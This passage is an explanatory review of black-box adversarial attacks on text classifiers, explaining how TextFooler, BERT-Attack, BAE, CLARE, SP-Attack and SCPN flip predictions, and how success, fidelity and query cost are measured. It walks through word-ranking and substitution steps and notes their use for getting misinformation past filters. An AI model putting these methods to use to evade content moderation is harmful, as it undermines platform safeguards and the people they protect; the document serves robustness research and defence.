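# Fidelity, success and effort in black-box adversarial text attacks

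## What an attack changes, what the attacker sees and how results are scored

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive or negative film reviews, spam or legitimate emails, and credible or non-credible news items. Online platforms run classifiers on users' posts, sometimes as a first filter before human moderators and sometimes with no human involved. An adversarial text attack rewords an input so that the classifier changes its answer while a human reader would not. Researchers use such attacks to measure robustness, which is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy when someone deliberately alters the input. They call the classifier under attack the victim model. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) traces the practice to work on images from 2013, in which researchers changed a neural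 network's answer by adding specially prepared noise that people could barely see.

Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels this invented review positive: "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and I left happy." A word-level attack replaces, inserts or deletes words but keeps the structure of the sentence. It might change only "superb" to "excellent". A rewriting attack paraphrases or restyles the whole sentence, and might submit "I went home happy: there isn't much story, but the cast is wonderful." Both new versions are as favourable as the original, so if the classifier labels either one negative, the attacker has an adversarial example.

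Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, put the requirement formally. For a victim model $F$, an original text $X$ and a changed text $X_{\text{adv}}$, both of these must hold:

$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ returns a similarity between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. One query to the victim shows whether the first half of the formula holds. The second half is much less objective, because $\mathrm{Sim}$ only approximates a reader's judgement and somebody has to choose $\epsilon$. If the attacker had replaced "superb" with "forgettable", the sentence might still have met a low $\epsilon$, and "negative" would then have been a defensible answer. The formula is meant to ensure that the correct label stays the same. Keeping the meaning usually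 ensures this, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an exception. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Image attacks avoid most of this difficulty. An attacker can change a pixel's numerical value by an amount too small to see, and the picture clearly still shows the same thing. Words can't be changed so gradually. An attacker can slightly shift the vector that represents "superb" inside the model, but the shifted vector corresponds to no word, and the nearest real word may mean something else. A reader can see any word swap that a classifier can register. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) record one partial exception: characters with no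 visible width, and letters from other alphabets that look identical to Latin ones. These tricks exploit the way computers encode text and leave the wording alone. When the wording does change, fidelity (how far the new text keeps the old meaning) is a matter of degree, and researchers have to measure it.

### What the attacker sees

How an attacker finds the right word or rewrite depends on what the victim model returns. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) distinguish four levels of access in *Learning to Attack*.

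With full internals, or white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute a gradient, which measures how fast the victim's error changes as each number in the input changes. Multiplying the gradient by the change in input that a replacement word would cause estimates the replacement's effect on the error. Roth and colleagues explain that a single backward pass through the network yields the gradient for the whole text, so the attacker can rank every candidate word without trying each one. The ranking is approximate because it assumes that the error changes almost linearly around the original text. Attackers rarely have the weights of a commercial service, and the remaining levels of access are all black-box.

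At the next level the victim returns a score with each answer, usually a probability for each class. Attacks that depend on these numbers are score-based, or "soft-label" in some papers. The attacker can no longer compute a gradient but can measure each word's influence by deleting it:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here $F_Y(X)$ is the victim's score for the correct class $Y$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. Suppose the score for "positive" is 0.94, and drops to 0.71 without "superb" and to 0.93 without "plot". The attacker then starts with "superb". Ranking the words in a thirteen-word review takes fourteen queries, one for the original and one per deletion, before the attacker tries any replacements. TextFooler, the word-level attack by Jin and colleagues, uses this kind of ranking.

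An attacker who sees scores can also tell when a failed attempt nearly changed the answer. Przybyła and colleagues describe an attack on a propaganda detector that was initially about 95% certain of the correct answer. After 26 reformulations, the attack found that changing the opening "Despite" to "Given" made the detector answer "no propaganda" with about 55% certainty. They count this as a good adversarial example, though a strict reader might object that "despite" and "given" relate two clauses in nearly opposite ways.

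Take the scores away and only the final label remains. Attacks at this level are hard-label attacks, which Zang and colleagues call decision-based. Deleting "superb" now returns "positive", and so does deleting "plot", which leaves the attacker with almost no idea of which word matters. What the attacker can still compute is a frequency. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PivotAttack*, keep a set of words $S$ fixed, alter other words at random, and estimate how often the label survives:

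$$p_S = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(z \mid S)}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(f(x) = f(z)\right)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the altered text $z$ keeps the label of the original $x$ and 0 otherwise. A high $p_S$ means that the words in $S$ keep the prediction from changing, so the attacker targets them. Each altered copy requires a query, so the attacker needs many queries to get some of the information that a score would have supplied directly. Other hard-label attacks start from a heavily altered text that already flips the label and work back towards the original.

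At the last level, the attacker sends no queries and sees no output from the victim. Blind attacks scramble characters, add distracting sentences or paraphrase. In 2020, Zang and colleagues judged most of them unsatisfactory and objected that sentence-level changes cannot guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Their assessment predates paraphrasing with large language models. An attacker without access to the victim can also attack a surrogate model, a classifier of their own whose gradients and scores they can see, and submit the successful texts to the victim. This relies on transfer, the tendency of texts that succeed against one model to succeed against another, and it works best when the attacker has training data similar to the victim's.

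Published experiments do not always fit a single level of access. Przybyła and colleagues argue that neither white-box nor strict black-box access resembles the position of someone trying to get past a platform's filter. BODEGA, their benchmark of four misinformation tasks, uses what they call grey-box access, in which the attacker may use scores, a general description of the victim's architecture and the training data. An attacker in BODEGA may therefore know more than one who can only submit texts and read the answers.

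### Counting flips

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked texts for which the attack flips the answer. Researchers normally attack only texts that the victim classified correctly to begin with, since an answer that was already wrong needs no attack. Accuracy after attack is the share of all texts that the victim still gets right when every successful change is in place. With $N$ texts, $C$ of them correct at first and $K$ of those flipped:

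$$\text{success rate} = \frac{K}{C} \qquad \text{accuracy after attack} = \frac{C - K}{N} = \frac{C}{N}\left(1 - \frac{K}{C}\right)$$

The second formula lets a reader compare papers that report accuracy with papers that report success rate. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut the accuracy of a classifier built on the language model BERT from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews. This implies a success rate of 1 − 11.5/86.0, or 86.6%, the same figure that Morris and colleagues list for this attack on this dataset.

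Neither measure accounts for whether the attack preserved the text's meaning. Suppose the victim model classifies 90 of 100 texts correctly and the attack flips its predictions on 54 of those, but readers who compare the original and altered versions accept only 27 of the 54 as unchanged in meaning.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before attack | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Reported success rate | 54 / 90 | 60% |
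| Success that readers accept | 27 / 90 | 30% |
| Accuracy after attack | (90 − 54) / 100 | 36% |
| Accuracy after attack, with rejected flips counted as failures | (90 − 27) / 100 | 63% |

The same experiment can be reported as a success rate of 60% or 30%, and the victim can appear broken (36% accuracy) or damaged but usable (63%). The success rate also depends on the denominator. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defines success as the number of wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples. If the attacker submits altered versions of all 100 texts, and the ten that the victim originally misclassified stay wrong, that definition gives 64%.

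### Measuring how much changed

The perturbation rate is the share of words that differ between the two versions. If the original has $L$ words, and the altered text has a different word at $d$ of those $L$ positions, then:

$$\text{perturbation rate} = \frac{d}{L}$$

Swapping "superb" for "excellent" changes one word in thirteen, a perturbation rate of 7.7%. The formula compares words at the same position in each text, so it makes sense only when the words stay in their places. For the full rewrite of the review, it gives a rate near 100% whether or not the meaning is preserved. A low perturbation rate is therefore evidence about word-level attacks, but it can't be used to compare them with rewriting.

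Edit distance copes with texts of different length. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, counted in words or in characters. BODEGA uses characters and converts the distance into a similarity:

$$\mathrm{Char}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{lev}(a, b)}{\max(|a|, |b|)}$$

Turning "superb" into "excellent" takes eight character edits. The longer version of the review has 63 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 8/63, or 0.87. The rewritten review scores far lower, even if it preserves the meaning, because edit distance measures only spelling.

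To get closer to meaning, researchers compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces for a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Jin and colleagues, like many later papers, take their vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network built for this purpose. Morris and colleagues report that its scores correlate with human similarity ratings at 0.782 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.865 for a version of BERT fine-tuned on the task. That is respectable for ordinary sentence pairs, but long texts with few changes are harder to score. When Liang and colleagues compared six hard-label attacks on Yelp reviews, which average 133 words in their data, every attack's similarity score was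 between 99.3 and 99.5 out of 100, although the share of altered words ranged from 1.0% to 3.4%. The vector for a whole review hardly changes when a single word is replaced, even if that word determines whether the review is positive or negative.

BERTScore compares texts word by word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed it for grading machine translations and image captions, and found that it agreed with human judgements better than earlier metrics did. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a vector that depends on its context. Each token then pairs up with its most similar counterpart in the other text, wherever that stands. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024), a survey of story-writing systems, sets out the formulas for an original $x$ and a candidate $\hat{x}$:

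$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x} \max_{\hat{x}_j \in \hat{x}} x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{\hat{x}_j \in \hat{x}} \max_{x_i \in x} x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Recall $R$ falls when the candidate leaves something out, precision $P$ falls when it adds something, and $F$ combines the two. BERTScore can pair words regardless of their order, so it suits rewrites much better than the perturbation rate does. Some users rescale the score with a baseline $b$ and report $(R - b)/(1 - b)$. With $b = 0.85$, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.67, so two papers can report very different numbers for the same pair of sentences.

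*BLEURT* (2020) instead uses a function $g_\theta(x, \hat{x})$ whose weights $\theta$ are learned from people's ratings. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) describes the training in three steps. The developers start from ordinary BERT, then train it on a large set of Wikipedia sentences paired with randomly altered copies to predict older similarity scores and whether one sentence follows from the other, and finally fine-tune it on data for the task at hand. Przybyła and colleagues chose BLEURT for BODEGA because the second step exposes it to contradictions, so a small edit such as an added "not" should lower the score sharply. They also say that it tracks human judgement better than BERTScore does.

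### From separate measures to a verdict

Morris and colleagues define four constraints on adversarial examples and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Semantics requires that the meaning survive, so changing the phrase to "a winter's day" violates it. Grammaticality rules out new errors, such as "Shall I compares thee". Overlap limits how many characters may differ, which matters for attacks that misspell words. Non-suspicion requires that the text look unaltered. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails this test because it keeps the sense and the grammar but is clearly not Shakespeare's wording. They propose testing non-suspicion by mixing real and altered texts and asking judges to tell them apart. An accuracy of 50% means that the judges are guessing.

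The constraints that apply depend on the use. Morris and colleagues do not expect paraphrase attacks to meet an overlap limit. They note that people who download a pirated document know somebody has altered it and do not mind. An attacker who drops a constraint or loosens its threshold has more texts to choose from and will flip more answers, so Roth and colleagues warn against comparing the success rates of attacks under different constraints.

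The usual practice fixes a similarity threshold and counts flips. BODEGA reverses this by requiring the flip and then grading the similarity:

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x^*) = \mathrm{Con}(x, x^*) \times \mathrm{Sem}(x, x^*) \times \mathrm{Char}(x, x^*)$$

$\mathrm{Con}$ is 1 if the victim's label changed and 0 if it did not, $\mathrm{Sem}$ is the BLEURT score limited to the range 0 to 1, and $\mathrm{Char}$ is the character similarity above. The benchmark averages this product over all the attacked texts, counting each failure as zero. The score does not require a choice of $\epsilon$, and a strong result on one factor cannot fully make up for a weak one on another. The product also favours attacks that change few characters. If both versions of the film review flip the label and earn 0.9 for meaning, the word swap scores 0.9 × 0.87, or 0.79, while a rewrite with a character similarity of 0.3 scores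 0.27. A low BODEGA score for a rewriting attack may therefore reflect lost meaning, few flips or only low character similarity, and the separate factors are needed to tell which.

### What an attack costs its user

Papers report the query count more often than any other part of effort, and it varies widely. Zang and colleagues cite a score-based attack that averaged more than 2,000 queries per adversarial example, while Liang and colleagues allow 100 per text in their main comparison. Extra queries can improve fidelity as well as success. In tests of hard-label attacks on film and Yelp reviews, *LBA* (2026) reports that the quality of its altered texts, measured by perturbation rate and similarity, kept improving as the query budget grew. BODEGA sets no limit and records the count, on the grounds that some services restrict submissions tightly and others hardly at all.

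Each query to a paid service adds to the cost of an attack, but another query to a victim model on the attacker's own machine costs almost nothing. Liang and colleagues, for example, ran their experiments on a single NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti graphics card. In a rewriting attack, the attacker may also pay for the model that writes the paraphrases, and that cost can grow even when the victim receives only one query.

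The access an attack requires also matters, since an attack that needs scores is useless against a service that returns only labels. Choosing settings takes effort too. *PivotAttack* lists eight values that its user must fix, including the share of the budget reserved for finding important words, a confidence threshold and the number of candidate replacements per word. Values tuned on one victim may not suit another, and a reported query count may leave out the trial runs used to choose them. Running published attacks now takes less skill. *TextAttack* (2020), a free software package, contains 16 that a user can run against a test model with a single command. Connecting one to a live service, and recognising when its output no longer means what the original meant, still takes some skill.

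These five demands cannot be combined into one number because attackers can trade one for another, at rates that differ from case to case. Using a surrogate model reduces queries to the victim but requires training data, computing time and skill. Morris and colleagues ran two search methods against the same victim under the same constraints. A greedy search succeeded on 91.1% of texts with 77 queries each, and a genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% with about 3,226. A researcher with a local copy of the victim could gain the extra four points by using some extra computing time, but an attacker whose account would be blocked after a hundred submissions could not.

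## The case for replacing single words

Supporters of word-level attacks point out that these attacks change little of the text. An attacker who replaces two words in a twenty-word review leaves the other eighteen as they were, in the same order, so the meaning could have changed in only two places. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* that paraphrases and added sentences change a text's form so much that it is hard to guarantee the original label is still correct. They add that misspellings damage the grammar and are easy to defend against. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) likewise say in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* that it is generally hard to keep a text close to its original meaning with sentence-level attacks.

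Word replacement also lends itself to systematic search because it gives the attacker a ready-made list of options, which a paraphrasing model does not. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, each word has a set of permitted substitutes, and the attacker picks at most one from each set. The film review about the thin plot has six content words, so fifty substitutes for each would give 51⁶, or about 17.6 billion, possible versions. That is too many to submit, but an attacker can change one word at a time, check the victim's score and undo any change that doesn't help.

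Supporters of this view usually add that word-level attacks fool classifiers more often than sentence-level attacks do. The papers that introduced the best-known word-level attacks offer little direct evidence for this, because they compare each new attack with older ones that replace or misspell words and leave out paraphrasing. The high success rates they report show that replacing words often works, but not that it works more often than rewriting sentences.

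### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, the 2019 attack by Jin and colleagues, became the baseline for most later work. It needs the victim's scores and begins by ranking the words by deletion. If deleting a word $w$ changes the answer from $Y$ to another class $\bar{Y}$, the ranking also counts the rise in the new class's score:

$$I_w = \left(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\right) + \left(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\right)$$

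The attack then drops words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. It starts with the highest-ranked word that remains.

For that word, TextFooler collects up to 50 synonyms, the words whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's. It uses "counter-fitted" vectors, which have been adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. In ordinary word vectors, "good" and "bad" end up close together because they occur in similar sentences. TextFooler keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. It then puts each one into the sentence and discards it if the new sentence's similarity to the original, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, is too low.

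The attack submits the surviving versions to the victim model. If any of them flip the label, it returns whichever of those is most similar to the original text. If none do, it keeps the replacement that most lowered the score for the correct label and moves to the next word on the list.

In the earlier film review, using invented scores, the victim model rates "positive" at 0.94, and "superb" ranks first. The vectors supply "excellent", "splendid", "magnificent" and "superbly", and the part-of-speech filter removes "superbly". The score falls to 0.66 with "excellent", 0.61 with "magnificent" and 0.58 with "splendid". None of these flips the label, so the attack keeps "splendid" and then replaces "happy" with "glad", which lowers the score to 0.47. The adversarial example is "The plot is thin, but the acting is splendid and I left glad." It changes two of the thirteen words, and although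 "left glad" is a little odd, the opinion is the same.

Most of the attack's effect on accuracy comes from how it ranks words. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in short film reviews but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% for the ranked attack. The sentence-similarity filter has a smaller effect. Removing it lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2% and average similarity from 0.65 to 0.58. In one review, the filtered attack changed "expressive" faces to "affective" ones, while the unfiltered attack used "diction". "Affective" is clearly the better substitute, but it is not a close synonym.

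Longer texts gave similar results. BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews dropped from 97.0% to 6.6% after TextFooler changed 13.9% of the words, and its accuracy on long film reviews dropped from 90.9% to 13.6% after TextFooler changed 6.1%. A fake-news detector was slightly more robust, falling from 97.8% to 19.3%. Jin and colleagues found that the attack easily made real articles look fake to the detector but had much more trouble making fake ones look real. Someone trying to get misinformation past a filter needs to make fake articles look real, so the overall drop in accuracy overstates the danger from that attacker.

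### Counting the queries

A rough count for an attack of this kind is:

$$Q = 1 + n + \sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the text, $m$ is the number of words the attack tries to replace, and $c_j$ is the number of candidates that survive the filters for the $j$-th of them. The 1 is the query for the original text. Ranking the words takes about 25 queries for a 25-word sentence and about 700 for a 700-word article, before the attacker tries any substitutions. If the attacker then tries twelve candidates at each of four words in the sentence, that adds 48 queries, for a total of 74. Trying twelve candidates at each of forty words in the article brings its total to 1,181.

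The measured query counts are higher. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues report 166 queries for film reviews averaging 20 words and 4,403 for news articles averaging 885 words. Ranking the words accounts for about 13% of the queries for film reviews and 20% for news articles, and nearly all the rest test substitutes. Ranking still sets a minimum, so an attacker limited to 50 queries would run out before ranking every word in a 60-word review.

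### Letting a language model propose the words

Critics of TextFooler usually object that its synonym list ignores context. The vector for "poor" is the same whether the word describes a family or a meal. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) point out in *BAE* that a synonym list could change "The restaurant service was poor" to "The restaurant service was broke". Jin and colleagues found the same fault in their own output, where "testify" replaced "shows" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another.

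Three attacks from 2020 address the objection by taking replacement words from a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. Its suggestions therefore depend on the sentence.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words much as TextFooler does, except that it masks each word instead of deleting it. To find substitutes, it runs the whole unmasked sentence through BERT once and takes the most likely words at each position. Keeping the original word visible steers the predictions towards related words. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT would predict "dog" just as readily. BERT stores rare words in pieces, so for those the attack combines candidate pieces and keeps the combinations that BERT rates as most natural.

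On Yelp reviews, Li, Ma and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words with 273 queries. They report that TextFooler reduced it to 6.6% by changing 12.8% of the words with 743 queries. The reviews averaged 157 words, so ranking the words at one query each takes more than half of the 273 queries. Better candidates reduce the number of substitutions tried, but not the number of queries needed for ranking.

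BAE hides the word before using BERT to predict substitutes, and can also insert a new word next to an existing one. It considers the 50 most likely words and rejects any result with a similarity below 0.8. On short film reviews, Garg and Ramakrishnan cut BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1% by replacing words, to 32.1% by inserting them, and to 19.2% by doing both at the same position. TextFooler cut it to 30.7% in the same test, so replacement alone worked better with the synonym list than with BERT's suggestions. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words suggested by BERT have little effect on a classifier built from BERT. But BERT-Attack also uses BERT against BERT and succeeds, which casts doubt on this explanation. Similarity thresholds may explain more of the difference between BAE and BERT-Attack. *Rethinking Word-level Adversarial Attack* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists a minimum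 of 0.8 for BAE and only 0.2 for BERT-Attack.

CLARE, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, adds a third operation: besides replacing and inserting words, it can merge two neighbouring words into one. For each operation at each position it builds a set of candidates $z$ from the model's vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$\mathcal{Z} = \{z \in \mathcal{V} : p_{\text{MLM}}(z \mid \tilde{x}) > k,\ \mathrm{Sim}(x, \tilde{x}_z) > \ell\}$$

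The text with its mask is $\tilde{x}$, and $\tilde{x}_z$ is the same text with $z$ filled in. The threshold $k$ sets how plausible the word must be under the language model, and $\ell$ sets how similar the whole text must stay to the original. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which builds on CLARE, gives $k$ as 0.005 and $\ell$ as 0.7. CLARE picks the word from each set that most lowers the correct label's score. It then applies the strongest changes first, at most one per position, until the label flips.

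CLARE thus ranks positions by the effect of the best available change at each one, which is more informative than the effect of a deletion but takes more queries. A 25-word sentence allows up to 75 operations. With the 50 candidates that Zhan and colleagues list for each operation in CLARE, the attacker could need 3,750 queries before applying the first change, although the thresholds remove many candidates and CLARE merges only noun phrases. Li, Zhang and colleagues do not include query counts among the five measures in their main results. On AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics, they report a success rate of 79.1% with 6.1% of words changed. CLARE added 0.17 grammatical errors per text, compared with 1.43 for TextFooler.

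Later tests of the same attacks on the same dataset, again with BERT as the victim, often gave much lower figures than the first reports:

| Attack | First report | Li, Zhang and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 86.7% | 56.1% | 65.2% | 50.6% |
| BERT-Attack | 88.7% | 63.4% | – | – |
| BAE | – | – | 19.3% | 17.9% |
| CLARE | 79.1% | 79.1% | 84.4% | – |

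The first-report figures for TextFooler and BERT-Attack are calculated from their published accuracies, and the third column of results comes from *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024). Each team trained its own victim model, and their settings sometimes differ. Zhan and colleagues list TextFooler's word-similarity threshold as 0.5, where Jin and colleagues give 0.7. A looser threshold should raise success, so it cannot explain why Zhan and colleagues report a lower rate. The early rates near 90% are best treated as historical results. Unlike the other attacks, CLARE did slightly better when another team tested it.

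The masked model does fix much of the awkwardness. Li, Zhang and colleagues show both kinds of attack on a news item about a network that would "deliver live television" to phone customers. In TextFooler's version, the chipmaker "is consolidation to doing viva television". CLARE's version is a normal sentence in which the network delivers "cable" television.

A masked model predicts which words fit the context, but a word of opposite meaning often fits perfectly, which weakens the argument from context. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may propose "bad", and they rely on the similarity filter to catch such cases. Li, Ma and colleagues remove antonyms with a dictionary, but only in sentiment tasks, and they concede that the remaining candidates can still be antonyms or irrelevant words. TextFooler gets some protection against antonyms from its counter-fitted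 vectors, whereas the masked model provides none.

The errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. A reader who sees "viva television" knows that something is wrong with the text. Nothing about "cable television" reveals the change, and the item is still about technology, so CLARE's sentence is a valid adversarial example for a topic classifier. But if the classifier judges whether news is credible, the attacker has changed the content it is supposed to judge.

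### How settings decide the result

An attack's reported success depends heavily on which substitutes its author allows. Zhan and colleagues argue that the rules for allowing substitutes matter much more than the search method, and that earlier papers often changed both at once. For example, one improved genetic algorithm used a better search but also allowed 50 candidates per word, up from 8 in its predecessor, so it is hard to tell how much each change helped.

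To separate the effects, they kept the search fixed and varied the rules, attacking 500 randomly chosen texts in each of two runs. On AG News, going from 10 candidates per word to 50 raised the success rate by 19% and the number of queries by 121%. The attack changed 15% fewer words, and similarity rose by just under 1%. A longer list is more likely to include one strong substitute that has the effect of two weak ones, which helps fidelity as well as success. If the percentages are relative changes, success per query fell to a little over half its previous level. Allowing more candidates made little difference when the substitutes came from a dictionary, since dictionaries list few for any one word.

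Similarity thresholds trade attack success for fidelity. Zhan and colleagues found that sentence-level thresholds lowered success, and that the Universal Sentence Encoder lowered it more than BERTScore did. CLARE shows the same trade-off on AG News. Removing its similarity threshold raised success from 79.1% to 82.4% and lowered average similarity from 0.76 to 0.70. Removing the plausibility threshold raised success to 95.7% and lowered similarity to 0.61.

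In tests by Zhan and colleagues, requiring each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word increased the number of grammatical errors, even though this filter is meant to protect grammar. One plausible reason is that the filter leaves fewer candidates, so the attack has to change more words. They did observe a slight rise in the number of words changed.

They then built two standard sets of rules. The strict set takes up to 20 candidates per word from HowNet, a database that organises words by units of meaning, and demands a BERTScore of at least 0.95. The loose set takes 20 candidates from the masked model RoBERTa and checks nothing else. Running TextFooler's search under each on AG News gave these results:

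| Rules | Success rate | Queries per success | Rise in perplexity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8.3% | 947 | 52% | 0.914 |
| TextFooler's own | 50.6% | 482 | 445% | 0.872 |
| Loose | 85.2% | 314 | 219% | 0.809 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a large rise means unnatural wording. TextFooler's own rules raise it twice as much as the loose ones, which supports choosing replacements that suit their context. The success rates are less favorable to the word-level view. With the same search and the same victim model, success ranges from 8% to 85%, and the 85% comes from rules that allow "bad" to replace "good". On film reviews, success was 28.7% under the strict rules and 96.4% under the loose ones. High success and well-preserved meaning were both achievable in these tests, but under different settings.

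The search method still matters once the rules are fixed. Greedy searches like TextFooler's commit to each choice, while genetic algorithms keep a population of altered texts and recombine them, which takes far more queries. Liu and colleagues propose a local search between the two. At each step it considers replacing another word, restoring an original word or swapping one change for another, and it makes whichever change helps the attack most. They tried it with the candidate lists of five earlier attacks on 26 models. It usually needed about a tenth of the queries of population-based searches, with equal or higher success, and it succeeded much more often than simple greedy methods with a moderate number of extra queries.

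Greedy choices go wrong because changes interact. Let $f(S)$ be the victim's probability of a wrong answer after a set of changes $S$. Greedy search would be reasonably safe if every change helped less as more changes accumulated, which mathematicians call submodularity:

$$f(X \cup \{e\}) - f(X) \geq f(Y \cup \{e\}) - f(Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y \text{ and } e \notin Y$$

Liu and colleagues give a counterexample from a BERT sentiment classifier, in which one substitution helped 63% more after another word had changed. Where the property holds, they prove that their search reaches at least half of the best possible $f$, provided that some word has more than two substitutes. This is a weak guarantee for an attacker. If the best set of changes would give the wrong class a probability of 0.9, the search is only guaranteed to reach 0.45, at which a two-class victim would still classify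 the text correctly. The measured savings in queries are the better argument for the method.

### Changing only one word

If small edits are good, a single edit should be best, and it is often enough. Xu and colleagues inspected successful examples from earlier attacks on short film reviews and found that only one word had changed in 49% of TextFooler's and 66% of CLARE's. The same words also kept turning up. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology.

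They measure this with a word's flip capability, $\kappa(w)$, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the word can flip when it replaces some word in them. A classifier's robustness to single-word changes is then one minus the average over its vocabulary $V$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w)$$

Testing every word at every position is impractical, since 10,000 sentences of 30 words and a vocabulary of 30,000 would require nine billion queries. Xu and colleagues use the classifier's gradient to estimate which replacements are likely to change its prediction, then check the most promising first. Even with this incomplete search, they found that 95% of words could change the prediction for at least 6.5% of texts.

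Their SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest flip capability and puts each one at every position in the target text, which gives 1,250 possible versions of a 25-word sentence. It submits versions drawn from this pool until it has found 50 flips or tried them all, then returns the flip with the best combined score for similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 93.5% of film reviews and 82.7% of AG News items, always with one changed word, while CLARE succeeded on 90.0% and 84.4%. The attacker already has a list of effective words, so it does not need to rank the words of each new text.

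Making that list requires gradients, so SP-Attack is only partly a black-box method. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider with access to the model could compute the list and leak it to people without access. The same list can help the defender. In the 2025 version of the paper in *Expert Systems*, extra training on single-word changes cut the attack's success rate by 30.4% on one classifier and 21.2% on another.

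A perturbation rate of one word per text looks like the strongest possible evidence of fidelity, but flip capability takes no account of meaning. The 50 words are the same for every text and need not be synonyms of anything they replace. Xu and colleagues say that SP-Attack preserves meaning better than earlier methods, and leave that to the final choice among the flips:

$$\text{score} = 3\cos\left(H(x'), H(x)\right) - 20\,\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x')}{\mathrm{PPL}(x)}$$

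$H$ is the sentence vector and PPL the perplexity. The weights heavily favour fluency. Suppose one flip has a similarity of 0.95 and raises perplexity by 20%, while another has a similarity of 0.70 and raises it by 10%. The first scores −21.15 and the second −19.90, so the attack returns the second, less similar text. The formula sets no minimum similarity, so the attack returns a flip and counts a success even if every flip it found changed the meaning.

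## The case for rewriting whole sentences

Researchers who favour rewriting whole sentences see little point in minimising the number of changed words, because a paraphrase can change nearly every word of a sentence and keep its meaning, while a single swapped word can reverse it. They argue that a paraphrasing system is designed to preserve meaning, whereas a word-level attack proposes substitutes and relies on filters to remove the bad ones. A paraphrasing system also writes complete sentences, which should read as ordinary text. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, claim that sentence-level attacks preserve the original meaning "almost perfectly". Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, call their attacks on Bangla classifiers "meaning-preserving by construction".

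Rewriting can also move a clause to the front, merge two sentences or make a formal review chatty, which an attack that replaces words one at a time cannot do. If a classifier was trained on texts with little variety of structure, an unfamiliar structure may cause it to misclassify a text even when every word is familiar.

### Controlling the syntax

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*. Their system, SCPN, takes a sentence and a template that outlines the new sentence's grammatical structure. One network expands the template into a full parse tree, and a second writes a paraphrase to fit it. Given a template that starts with a prepositional phrase, SCPN turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier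 that had labelled the original correctly got the paraphrase wrong.

Training SCPN requires millions of pairs of sentences that have the same meaning but different structures. Iyyer and colleagues used more than 50 million pairs, which were made by machine-translating the Czech half of a Czech-English corpus into English and pairing each translation with the existing English sentence. They labelled the structures with a parser and released the trained models, so a later attacker needs only to download the models and run a parser.

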